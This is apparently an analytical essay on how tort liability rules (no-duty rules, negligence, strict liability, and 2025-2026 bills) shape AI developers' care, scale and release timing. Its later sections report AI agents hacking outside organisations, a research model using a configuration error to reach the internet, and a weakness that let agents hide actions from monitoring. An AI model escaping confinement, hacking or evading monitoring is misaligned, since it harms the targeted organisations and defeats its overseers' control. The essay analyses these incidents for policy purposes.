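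Strict liability to everyone solves this problem. The developer would keep only 6 if it served six customers without the safeguard, so it serves all ten with the safeguard. A no-duty rule also stops the developer turning customers away, but for a worse reason. If the court counted only covered victims, the safeguard would not become compulsory until the thirty-first customer, so the developer would serve all ten without it. Society would gain 10.

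*Insufficient Analysis of Insufficient Activity*, a critical reply to Gilo and Guttel, describes them as sometimes imposing liability for omitting a precaution that fails Hand's test, if the threat of liability removes the reason to keep an activity small. Grady, in *Another Theory of Insufficient Activity Levels*, agrees with them that a negligence rule can lead people to do too little of an activity but disagrees about how this happens.

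The effect occurs only if the extra business is worth less than the precaution. In the example, the four extra customers are worth 24 and the safeguard costs 30. If twelve businesses wanted the model, the developer would buy the safeguard and serve them all. A company that hopes for hundreds of millions of users is unlikely to stop growing to avoid paying for one safeguard, so the problem seems more likely among small firms.

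### Harm that grows faster than use

The analysis so far assumes that doubling an activity doubles the harm. Daughety and Reinganum (2013), in *Cumulative Harm, Products Liability, and Bilateral Care*, study products for which this is false, such as painkillers whose side effects become more likely and more severe as the dose rises. The right level of care and the right amount of use then depend on each other.

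Harm from AI agents might grow faster than their number if they can work together or get in each other's way. Suppose that n agents cause expected harm of n², and that monitoring costs 2 per agent and halves the harm. Monitoring three agents costs 6 and prevents 4.5, while monitoring ten costs 20 and prevents 50. Monitoring is worthwhile above four agents if harm to all victims counts, but only above twenty if just the harm to covered victims counts and they bear a fifth of the total. Without monitoring, the tenth agent adds 19 to the harm, although the average is 10 per agent. A developer that is strictly liable to everyone takes the full 19 into account. A flat tax per agent set at the average harm would let it run too many.

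Daughety and Reinganum's own results concern a firm with market power whose victims are its customers. Under strict liability, the firm takes the right care for the amount it sells, but it sells too little. Without liability, customers who know the risk reduce the price they will pay by the harm from the last unit, which exceeds the average harm per unit, so the firm takes too much care. The firm prefers strict liability to this price reduction, so under negligence it deliberately falls short of the standard of care. The last two results depend on customers lowering the price they will pay, so they don't apply when the victims are strangers.

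### Choosing a release date

Suppose a developer has a finished model and could test it for up to four months before release. The first month would cut expected harm by 10, the second by 6, the third by 4 and the fourth by 1. A quarter of that harm falls on covered victims, and each month costs the developer 2.

Under strict liability to everyone, the developer tests for three months, because the third month saves it 4 and the fourth would save only 1. If only covered victims can sue, it tests for one month, because the first month saves it 2.5 and the second would save only 1.5. With no liability, it releases immediately.

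The public may also lose from a delay. If people would gain 3 a month from the model beyond what they pay for it, a month of testing is worthwhile only if it prevents more than 5 of harm. The best delay is then two months.

| Months of testing | Total harm prevented | Net gain if delay costs only the developer | Net gain if delay also costs the public 3 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
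| 1 | 10 | 8 | 5 |
| 2 | 16 | 12 | **6** |
| 3 | 20 | **14** | 5 |
| 4 | 21 | 13 | 1 |

In the last column, one month and three months are equally good. Under strict liability to everyone, the developer waits too long because it ignores what the public loses from the delay. If it is liable to only a quarter of the victims, it releases too soon. A no-duty rule that excluded between half and two-thirds of the harm would lead it to wait exactly two months. This is Hylton's subsidy argument applied to release dates, and it works better here than it did for deliveries.

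But the same exclusion would weaken precautions that don't delay release, such as monitoring the model afterward. Strict liability with one of Shavell's subsidies, here 3 for each month the model is available, also leads to two months of testing, but without weakening those precautions.

Under negligence, a developer that has taken all the other precautions courts require will release at once if courts refuse to judge the release date, no matter who can sue. If courts do judge the date, and weigh all the gains and losses, they will require two months of testing. When everyone can sue, the developer complies, because skipping both months would save it 4 but cost it 16 in damages. When victims can sue for only a quarter of the harm, and the developer pays only for harm that the missing tests would have prevented, it tests for one month. This costs it 3.5 in total, including 1.5 in damages for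 skipping the second month, compared with 4 for testing for both months.

A court could also mistakenly count the whole public's loss from a delay but, because of a no-duty rule, only the harm to covered victims that the delay prevents. A month of testing would then appear to cause a loss of 5 and prevent at most 2.5 in harm, so the court would require no testing.

### Liability and the launch of self-driving cars

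*Smart Products* (Dawid and Muehlheusser, 2020) has a fuller model of how liability affects a launch. In the model, one company can develop self-driving cars. It starts with no safety knowledge and builds up a stock of it, which lowers the accident rate of the cars it sells from then on. It launches when the cars are safe enough to sell at a profit. After an accident, the company pays a fraction β of the damage and its customers bear the rest. Customers don't fully account for their share when they buy, partly because many drivers are under-insured.

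A no-duty rule that excluded some victims would lower β. In the model, a lower β makes the cars less safe in the long run but brings the launch forward. It can also make the early cars safer, because the company recovers its spending on safety only by selling cars. When strict liability delays the launch and reduces sales, the company has less reason to invest in the early years. If development costs are neither very high nor very low, the company abandons the project once β passes a certain level.

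Dawid and Muehlheusser fitted the model to the American car market, using 7.4 accidents a year per 100 conventional cars and damage of about $39,000 per damaged vehicle. They concluded that the early losses from stricter liability outweigh the later gains, so under this form of strict liability the makers of self-driving cars should face no more liability than carmakers already do. Negligence with a well-chosen safety standard reduced the delay and might do better than strict liability. A rule that banned sales below a minimum level of safety worked much like negligence.

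This is a better argument for limiting liability than most of those judges have given, but its strength depends on what the new product replaces. Road accidents killed 32,999 people in the United States in 2010, so delaying safer cars means more deaths. Delaying a new chatbot doesn't usually leave people exposed to an older product that dangerous. The company in Dawid and Muehlheusser's model also has some reason to invest in safety even when β is zero, because the damage then falls on customers rather than strangers, and customers pay less for an unsafe car.

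### Whether waiting teaches anyone anything

The developer in the testing example knows how much each month of testing will help. In reality, nobody knows how dangerous a new technology will be, and economists disagree about how society finds out.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that people learn by waiting. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch to a new technology that grows faster than the old one but might lead to a disaster. If the disaster happens, some sectors can't switch back. The longer people go without a disaster, the more confident they become that it won't happen. In the paper's numerical illustration, the technology initially has a 20% chance of being disastrous, and if it is, the disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 years without a disaster, that chance has fallen to about 8%.

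Gradual adoption is therefore best, starting in the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage. In the illustration, full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows 1.8 points faster. A faster-growing technology should spread more slowly because a disaster does more damage when the technology is more capable. Faster growth also makes the distant future more valuable, so a short delay matters less. But in sectors where the damage would be smaller than what the technology produces, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

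Companies adopt too early if they bear only part of the damage. The tax that would correct this in a given sector is

τ = μλη(δ − γ)Q / (ρ − g)

Here μλ is the current yearly rate at which people expect the disaster, η is the chance that the sector can't switch back, δ is the damage and γ is the part of the damage that the company bears. Both δ and γ are measured relative to Q, the quality of the technology. Dividing by the discount rate ρ minus the growth rate g converts a growing yearly loss into its present value.

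The model doesn't include a no-duty rule, but such a rule would lower γ, so the tax would have to rise to compensate. The formula also assumes that γ is large enough that companies would give up the technology after a disaster if they could. If a no-duty rule made γ much smaller than the value of what the technology produces, companies would keep using it after a disaster.

*How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (Gans, 2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion by changing the assumption about how people learn. If people discover harms only by using AI, they lose its benefits and learn nothing while they wait, which generally favours faster adoption. The case is stronger when adoption is reversible. Economic Policy's summary of Gans's argument, *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, gives misinformation and disruption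 to education as examples of harms that are hard to assess before people use the technology.

The disagreement is partly about which harms matter most. Testers can check before release whether a model will help someone make a weapon, but they can't find out in a laboratory whether a generation of schoolchildren will stop learning to write. Gans's argument is weakest for models with published weights, because nobody can recall the copies, and for catastrophes, because one has to happen before anyone can learn from it. Acemoglu and Lensman chose plausible numbers for their timescale to illustrate the theory, not to make a forecast. They admit that the true numbers are very uncertain and accept that early use might teach people something.

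In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) allow both ways of learning. Their regulator doesn't know what the company knows or how much of the harm it takes into account. They show that the regulator gets the best worst-case guarantee by capping the technology's scale and adjusting the cap as it learns more. A company that scales more slowly than the cap allows does so because it might learn something bad later, and on average that caution helps society too. The guarantee holds even for companies that care much less about the losses than society does, so less would depend on who can sue if the cap were well enforced. But a rule that does best in the worst case can be too cautious in ordinary cases, and the proof relies on the assumption that companies can't scale back down.

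### When the developer is more optimistic than the regulator

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) consider a developer that can release a product to everyone or try it on a limited number of users first, then decide whether to continue. If the developer and the regulator agree about the risk, making the developer pay for all the harm that occurs leads it to test on the right number of people and withdraw the right products. If the developer is more optimistic than the regulator, it expects to pay too little, so it releases too much.

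In the testing example, a developer that expects only a quarter of the true harm will test for one month under full strict liability, just as it would if the law excluded three-quarters of the victims. Optimism and a no-duty rule together reduce testing further. If the developer expects half of the harm and will have to pay for only a quarter of it, it expects the first month of testing to save it 1.25. That is less than the month's cost of 2, so it releases at once.

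Guerreiro and colleagues propose that the regulator limit the number of users in the first stage, then approve or ban the product after seeing the results. This also works when developers can't pay for all the harm they cause. When the paper was first presented, people doubted that any company would hold a product back to learn about its risks to society. Guerreiro and colleagues now cite Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to give only selected users access to its Claude Mythos model.

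The proposal by Guerreiro and colleagues looks good partly because they judge outcomes by society's beliefs about the risk and assume the regulator shares those beliefs. If the regulator is too pessimistic, it will keep useful products off the market, and an optimistic developer will have been right to object. Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, finds that liability does better than advance restrictions in most of the scenarios he considers. Guerreiro and colleagues agree that liability works well when developers know much more than regulators, mostly agree with them about the risk, and can pay for the harm. It is doubtful that frontier AI meets the last two conditions.

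*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to analyze how long staged access should give defenders a model before attackers can get it. Defenders benefit from getting the model first. If both sides get it on the same day, they can both work harder without either gaining an advantage. The best head start balances the extra protection against what the developer loses by delaying the wider release. A month of restricted access could therefore prevent more harm than a month in which nobody outside the company has the model, and the public would give up less.

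### Rivals

Competition makes waiting cost a developer more than it costs society. Suppose there are two developers like the one in the testing example, and whichever releases first takes business worth 3 from the other for each month it is ahead. A month of testing now costs a developer 5 instead of 2, but the extra 3 goes to its rival. If the public loses nothing from a delay, it is still best for society if both test for three months.

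Under strict liability to everyone, each now tests for two months, because a third month would save 4 in damages and cost 5. If the no-duty rule limits liability to a quarter of the harm, each releases at once. Both would be better off if they each tested for a month, since each would save 2.5 in damages at a cost of 2, but either could then gain by releasing first. Competition therefore shortens testing by a month under either liability rule, which eliminates testing under the no-duty rule.

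Negligence doesn't necessarily solve the problem. If courts required three months and everyone could sue, a developer that skipped the last month would pay 4 in damages and gain 5. A regulator that could stop both developers from releasing early would do better, and neither developer would lose business to the other. But the regulator would have to control both, which is difficult if one is abroad.

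*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) treats a foreign rival as a deadline. The model covers the period in which AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts, which takes 18 months at full speed. Most of its numbers come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which thinks a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. A developer can therefore take up to 30 months. The regulator also wants to keep the risk of catastrophe at about 1% a month or lower.

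Safety research in this model resembles the safeguard that cost 30, because what a developer learns protects every later AI model. By the end, the risk without safety research would be about 57 times the limit, so the research would have to halve it nearly six times. That would take at least 17.2 months, even if the developer devoted all its computing power to safety. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy could meet both the risk limit and the deadline. Gan stresses that nobody has measured this productivity.

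His main proposal is to do the safety research first and then follow the original development schedule. The loss from delay is limited because the developer's computing power quadruples each year. A developer that starts a year late can keep to the original pace with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and can put the rest into safety. If safety research is only just productive enough for this plan to meet both conditions, the probability of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. If it is as productive as he assumes, the version of the plan with the smallest loss to customers starts with 7.5 months of safety research, and they lose 4.1%.

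The 75% figure is a judgement by the AI Futures Project, and a different starting figure would change the results a great deal. In Gan's model, a regulator imposes the delay, whereas a developer acting alone would compare the cost of those months with the damages it expected to pay. There might be no court left to award damages after a loss of control over AI.

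## Liability law and deployment decisions in 2025 and 2026

The models of release dates use a single figure for the share of harm that a developer expects to pay for. Lawmakers spent much of 2025 and 2026 arguing over how large that share should be. A bill in Illinois would set it close to zero for the largest disasters, while a campaign group's model bill would set it at the full amount. Over the same period, AI agents broke into organisations that had no dealings with the agents' makers, and OpenAI temporarily stopped training its best models. There is little evidence that the threat of lawsuits caused that pause.

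### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. It treats software as a product, and EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495* includes a recital that treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused her harm, but not that the developer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires.

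Only individuals can claim under the directive. They can recover for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data, along with any financial loss that follows from these. The directive does not cover property used only for work, or data used for work. Companies cannot claim for their own losses, but an insurer that has paid an injured person can take over that person's claim.

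The directive doesn't cover financial loss alone. If an AI agent shuts down a payment network, a self-employed baker who can't take orders for a day can't claim under it, and neither can the company that runs the network. Both could still sue under national negligence law, which the directive leaves in place, but those claims would depend on whether their country's courts recognise a duty.

The defect test puts the directive between negligence and strict liability. Suppose that in the delivery example an omitted precaution counts as a defect, and that half of the harm remaining after due care also comes from defects. If everyone could sue, a careful trip would cost the firm 2 for care and 2 in damages, while a careless one would cost it 7 in damages. The firm would take care and make eight trips, for a net social gain of 16. If only the people hit by the vans can sue, a careful trip costs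 the firm 2 + 1 = 3 and a careless one 1 + 1 = 2. The firm then stops taking care and makes ten trips, for a net social loss of 20.

The directive therefore looks better suited to making chatbots safe for their users than to stopping AI agents from breaking into companies' computer systems. It also does little to limit scale, because a developer doesn't pay for harm caused by a product that is as safe as people are entitled to expect.

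A court must presume a defect if the developer fails to hand over relevant evidence, or if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. The developer can rebut either presumption. These presumptions deal with one of the problems behind Weil's argument for strict liability, that a victim may be unable to find out which precaution the developer left out. Even with them, a developer escapes liability if it proves that the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect.

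That defence is narrower for a chatbot than for a toaster. The relevant knowledge includes whatever scientists learn while the product is still within the manufacturer's control, and a developer controls a model that runs on its own servers. The developer also can't avoid liability by arguing that the defect appeared after launch if a missing safety update caused it. Both rules give developers a reason to keep working on a model's safety after release.

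The directive also doesn't reduce a developer's liability when someone else's act contributed to the harm. If a model was defective because it would help a poisoner, the developer would owe the victim full compensation, even though the poisoner was the main culprit. The gun manufacturers in Hamilton, by contrast, owed no duty partly because they were so remote from the criminals.

### A model bill for catastrophes

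The strict liability bill that the Future of Life Institute published in July 2026 covers only disasters. The institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) defines a disaster as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Anyone hurt in a smaller accident would rely on existing law, which the bill would not change.

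Developers of frontier models would pay for all catastrophic harm their models cause, whether or not there was a defect, and could not argue in their defense that a model had acted on its own. Businesses that use or resell the models would be exempt. A developer could not use a contract to make those businesses cover its damages.

In Shavell's model, this is the rule that gets both care and scale right, provided that developers can pay and outsiders gain little from the activity. Neither condition clearly holds. In Weil's example, a developer with $100 billion in assets can't pay for a $1 trillion disaster under any rule. Weil would require insurance, but the institute's summary doesn't list such a requirement. The bill would, however, make every frontier developer in a model's chain of development liable for the full damages, so if one company builds on another's model, victims could collect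 from the assets of both.

Benefits to others matter most when a developer publishes a model's weights. For five years after publication, the developer would be strictly liable for any reasonably foreseeable catastrophe caused by its model or by someone else's modified version, but it would receive nothing for the research that publication makes possible. The economic model predicts that developers would publish weights less often and would withhold some whose publication would have done more good than harm.

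The bill counts harm from a single event or over any twelve months, and the annual threshold could also produce odd results. Suppose courts added up separate deaths, and a model caused one death a year for every 5 million users. A developer with 400 million users would cause 80 deaths, and its victims would have to rely on existing law. A developer with 600 million would cause 120 deaths and would be strictly liable for all of them. A developer approaching 500 million users would therefore have a strong reason either to make its model safer or to stop growing, which is the problem Gilo and Guttel described.

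A companion bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would do more for victims of smaller accidents. It would classify frontier models as products under state law and their developers as manufacturers, unless someone else has substantially altered the model. Both bills are templates, so neither is binding until a legislature adopts it.

### The Illinois shield

In February 2026 Illinois state senator Bill Cunningham filed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444), which would protect developers from claims over disasters of a similar size. A developer would not be liable for "critical harms" unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. Cutinello reported that the bill was an initiative of OpenAI.

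A critical harm is the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, that the model caused or materially enabled. The harm must come either from someone creating or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from the model doing something, without meaningful human involvement, that would be a crime if a person did it.

To qualify for the shield, the developer would have to publish a safety protocol, follow it until the model's release, and publish a report of its test results. The protocol must describe the developer's tests, danger thresholds and safeguards, but the bill sets no minimum standard for them. In Hand's terms, the developer would choose its own level of due care. Under the bill's wording, a developer would keep the shield even if it stopped monitoring its model the day after release.

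A developer could also qualify by agreeing to be bound by the safety requirements adopted under the EU's AI Act, or by giving a federal agency access to its models for testing. These options are more demanding, and either would put an outsider in a position to object to a weak protocol, but developers could choose the easier route instead.

The shield works like a no-duty rule, except that whether victims can recover damages depends on the size of the disaster instead of their relationship to the developer. A developer whose carelessness creates a 2% chance of destroying $900 million of property would expect to pay $18 million. If the same chance were of destroying $5 billion of property, the developer would expect to pay nothing.

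Developers would still take shared precautions, which prevent both small and large accidents, if preventing the small ones was reason enough. Training an agent not to break into computers, for example, prevents minor break-ins as well as huge ones. But stopping a model from helping to make a biological weapon mostly prevents mass deaths, so the shield would remove nearly all of negligence law's incentive to do it. Developers would still have to avoid being found reckless, but *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) quotes Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, as calling that a very low bar for them to clear.

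OpenAI told Wired that the bill would reduce the risk of serious harm while letting the technology reach people and businesses. This resembles Hylton's argument for subsidising useful activities and has the same weakness. In the delivery example, removing liability was worthwhile only when each trip brought outsiders a very large benefit. Nobody has shown that developers would withhold many useful models without the liability shield.

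Anthropic opposed the bill, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". It supported another bill, SB 3261, which would make developers liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. SB 3261 would cover emotional harm that negligence law often leaves out, but only for children. Its provisions on catastrophes would require developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, but would not give victims a new claim.

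SB 3444 has stalled. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) records that the Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May, and BillTrack50 (2026) lists no later step. Experts had told Munis in April that it was unlikely to pass. The state's senators were more receptive to SB 315. The Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen advances new AI safety measure to address catastrophic risks, increasing transparency* describes it as requiring large developers to assess catastrophic risks. SB 315 puts regulatory pressure on developers but does not change who can sue them.

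### Bills in Congress

A 2025 federal bill from Senator Cynthia Lummis, the RISE Act, would also protect developers, though more narrowly. PYMNTS reports that it would give developers immunity when licensed professionals such as doctors and engineers use their tools, provided the developers publish key design specifications and a model card (a document describing the model). If professionals understood those documents and faced claims themselves, they would pay less for a riskier tool, so its developer would bear the cost of the risk through lower prices. But a busy doctor may not be able to tell a good model from a bad one by reading its specifications, in which case developers would have little reason to take care.

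Most of the other bills would let more people sue. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act. *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), from Hawley's office, presents the bill as applying the law that already covers toy cars to chatbots. The bill would allow claims for bad design and inadequate warnings, among others. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025), a business using a developer's model could ask to be dropped from a case if the developer was available and solvent.

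Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft bill of March 2026 goes further, because it would cover losses that no-duty rules commonly exclude. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026) lists financial harm, damage to reputation and psychological anguish among the losses the bill would cover.

In response to the attacks by AI agents in 2026, members of Congress made two narrower proposals in October. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would make developers civilly and criminally liable if they failed to put reasonable safeguards on an agent that they knew, or had reason to know, was capable of hacking. A week later Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it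 easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.

| Proposal | Who gains or loses a claim | Liability rule | Predicted effect on care | Predicted effect on scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE Act | People harmed through a professional's use of AI lose claims against the developer | Conditional immunity | Weaker, unless professionals can judge the tools | More use, unless professionals who fear claims cut back |
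| AI LEAD Act | Individuals gain a federal claim | Product liability | Stronger | Somewhat less use, because developers also pay for some defects that care would have missed |
| Blackburn's draft | People with financial, emotional or reputational harm gain claims | Negligence, strict liability and warranty | Stronger, including for precautions that protect only people who cannot sue now | Less use where strict liability applies |
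| AI Agent Accountability Act | Victims of hacking by agents gain claims | For developers, close to negligence | Stronger against hacking | Little change, since a developer with reasonable safeguards owes nothing |
| CLAIM Act | Third parties harmed by agents could sue more easily | Depends on the final text | Stronger | Depends on the final text |

Hawley said that his bill would give companies "every incentive to keep their products safe". In Shavell's model, the bill would give them an incentive to adopt the safeguards that courts consider reasonable, but it would not stop a company with those safeguards from running ten times as many agents, even if each still posed a small risk to strangers.

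The phrase "duty of care" also appears in a bill that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating in September. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that developers would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and that the government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe. Nobody had published a text by then. If the government alone could enforce this duty, victims would be no better able to sue than before. However, a power to block releases would affect when models are released more directly than damages do.

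The same bill would override state AI laws, as would a 269-page draft that a group of House members released in June (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Overriding state law could have the same effect as a no-duty rule if it removed people's right to sue under state tort law without replacing it. Whether it did would depend on the exceptions for ordinary injury claims, so a short clause on those claims could matter more than the sections about safety.

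None of these federal proposals appears to have become law by the start of December 2026. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a survey by the law firm Crowell & Moring, still treated the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act as proposals in mid-November. Bills that don't pass before the current Congress ends in early January will have to be reintroduced.

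The next Congress may be friendlier to them. Democrats won both chambers in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan was reworking a separate safety bill so that it would override only weaker state laws. But President Trump can veto the new Congress's bills, and he has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation. His administration is less hostile to liability than his record on regulation might suggest. FedScoop's *Treasury nominee noncommittal on responsibility for rogue AI agents in accounts* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers in September that making AI companies liable for what they build was the best way to guarantee safety.

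### Agents that reached outsiders

One measure of how much of an AI developer's activity could hurt people is the number of users. *States Step in Where Congress Stalls on AI Safeguards for Kids* (Tulfo and Liu, 2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 72% of teenagers had used an AI companion at least once. Another measure is the number of agents at work, which is probably better for people who aren't customers. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, reported that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents were involved in the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face attack in July, and that about 700 joined the attack.

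OpenAI blames the attack mainly on a research model that it used only internally, and says its models turned to hacking to solve hard tasks. *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an article by the law firm Dickinson Wright, describes several other cases. In May, an attack involving hundreds of software packages forced RubyGems, a site where programmers share code, to stop accepting new accounts. Independent researchers later linked that attack to OpenAI's agents, and OpenAI said it was investigating. Agents also targeted an Australian government website that holds health information, and scanned the United Nations' website more than 16,500 times.

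By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (Reuters, in The Straits Times, 2026). Anthropic has disclosed that its agents reached three outside organisations.

These organisations are strangers in the economic model's sense, because they weren't buying the agent and so could not have paid less for a riskier one. An internal research model has no customers, so its developer can't lose sales by making it dangerous. The developer's only reasons to make it safe are liability, regulation and its own concern for safety and reputation.

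Most of the laws described above would do little for them. Companies and governments can't claim under the EU directive. Even a person injured by an internal model might have no claim, because a manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service in the EU. The Hugging Face attack seems too small to count as a catastrophe under the Future of Life Institute's bill. For the same reason, SB 3444 would not have protected OpenAI from claims over the attack. The AI Agent Accountability Act fits much better, since it would apply if OpenAI had reason to know that its agents could hack and did not take reasonable precautions.

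Victims that have a claim may also choose not to sue. Dickinson Wright identifies two lawsuits that followed the attacks, and neither came from an organisation whose systems the agents had entered. A nonprofit brought one under California's laws on computer access and unfair competition. Florida's attorney general brought the other and has asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safety guardrails approved by a third party. Perhaps the organisations lost too little to justify a lawsuit, or preferred to settle privately. In Shavell's terms, an injurer that victims rarely sue has weak incentives to take care, even when it owes them a duty.

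Unlike damages, an order like the one Florida wants would not require the court to estimate anybody's losses, and it would affect models that hadn't yet hurt anyone. It would also make the timing of a model's development depend on whether the developer had taken a precaution, which judges find easier to assess than how much AI there should be.

### What OpenAI paused, and why

OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models in September, after one of its research models used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The company said it used the pause to strengthen its defences. It had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and blocked internet access. Training resumed on 1 October.

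This was both a delay and a set of precautions, like a month of testing in the release-date example. OpenAI seems to have learned from it, because the agents found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a tool that many websites use to compress data. That counts against the strongest version of Gans's argument, though these flaws were a kind of danger that a laboratory can test for.

How much the pause improved safety is less clear. METR and Redwood Research, another evaluation group, reported in October that an earlier review had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes.

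Dickinson Wright reports that OpenAI also held back a model that did not meet its safety standards. This was presumably GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved that model after internal tests in which it did not reliably stay within the limits set for it.

OpenAI gave security and safety as its reasons and didn't mention damages, insurance or a settlement. The omission is weak evidence about its motives. A company facing lawsuits has good reason not to say that it stopped for fear of being sued, because a claimant's lawyer would read that statement to the jury.

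OpenAI later used the slowdown in its defence against the nonprofit's lawsuit, which is the closest thing to a direct link between liability law and the decision to pause. The company pointed out that it had slowed development, held back a model and published a technical report on the attack. Its lawyers may have foreseen this defence when the company decided to pause, or they may have used what was available after it was sued.

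The industry's requests suggest that rivalry also mattered. *US senators warn White House that AI-enabled cyber threats are outpacing defences* (2026) reports that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX had all called for a coordinated slowdown. In the earlier example, two developers both gained if they waited together, but each lost business by waiting alone. Executives in that position would probably ask for coordination whether or not they feared lawsuits.

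Hawley opposes giving AI companies an antitrust exemption, which they might need before agreeing to slow down together, and wants to rely on liability instead. He worries that companies allowed to cooperate on safety would also cooperate on prices or keep out competitors. In the two-developer example, full liability made both developers test for longer but didn't remove the pressure to release first. The example doesn't account for the risks to competition that worry Hawley.

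### Contracts and insurance

Companies have responded to liability more visibly in their contracts. Dickinson Wright reports that one major AI provider changed its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Some banks similarly hold their customers responsible when an AI agent misuses an account.

A contract can't take away the right to sue from someone who never signed it, but it can determine who ends up paying. If a hospital has to cover every claim over a medical chatbot but can't judge how often the chatbot is wrong, much of the incentive to make the chatbot safer shifts from the developer to the hospital, which can't retrain the model. The Future of Life Institute's bill would ban such terms for the harm it covers, and Blackburn's draft would make unreasonable limits on liability unenforceable.

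Insurance could in principle slow a release, since an insurer might refuse to cover a model until the developer had tested it properly. Law360's *2026 State AI Bills That Could Expand Liability, Insurance Risk* (2026) advises underwriters to follow state bills that would create new claims over deepfakes, AI companions and medical uses of AI. But the public record of these pauses contains no example of an insurance policy that changed a launch date.

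### A product that changed after a lawsuit

Character.AI's removal of open-ended chat for users under 18 in 2025 is a more plausible example of liability affecting deployment. The company made the change while it was defending Megan Garcia's lawsuit over her son's suicide. In the model's terms, this was a cut in activity, because the company stopped offering the product to a whole group of people instead of only making it safer for them.

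The people who lost the feature were the kind who could sue, as the theory predicts. But parents, journalists and legislators were also pressing for restrictions, and Tulfo and Liu credit the high-profile lawsuits with helping to start a wave of state bills. A lawsuit can therefore change a company's behaviour by frightening its customers or attracting regulators, even if the company expects to pay little in damages. A ruling that developers owed no duty to such victims would remove the damages and probably much of the publicity, since fewer families would sue. Denying a duty could then have a larger effect than removing the expected damages alone would.

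OpenAI's pause is even harder to attribute to one cause. An intruding agent embarrasses a company, worries its staff, invites new laws and exposes it to lawsuits, all in the same week. No similar developer had the same incidents but was immune from lawsuits, so nobody can say how long the pause would have lasted without liability. Helland and Tabarrok could compare planes a little under and a little over 18 years old, but the American record of 2026 has no such clear dividing line between AI models.

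The EU directive might provide evidence of how liability affects deployment decisions. Because it applies only to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, researchers could compare models launched shortly before and after that date, or check whether developers start launching later in Europe than in the United States. They would have to separate the directive's effect from that of the EU's AI Act, which can also delay launches. Developers can also choose their launch dates. A rush of releases in the first week of December would be good evidence that liability affects timing, but it would make the models on either side of the deadline harder to compare.
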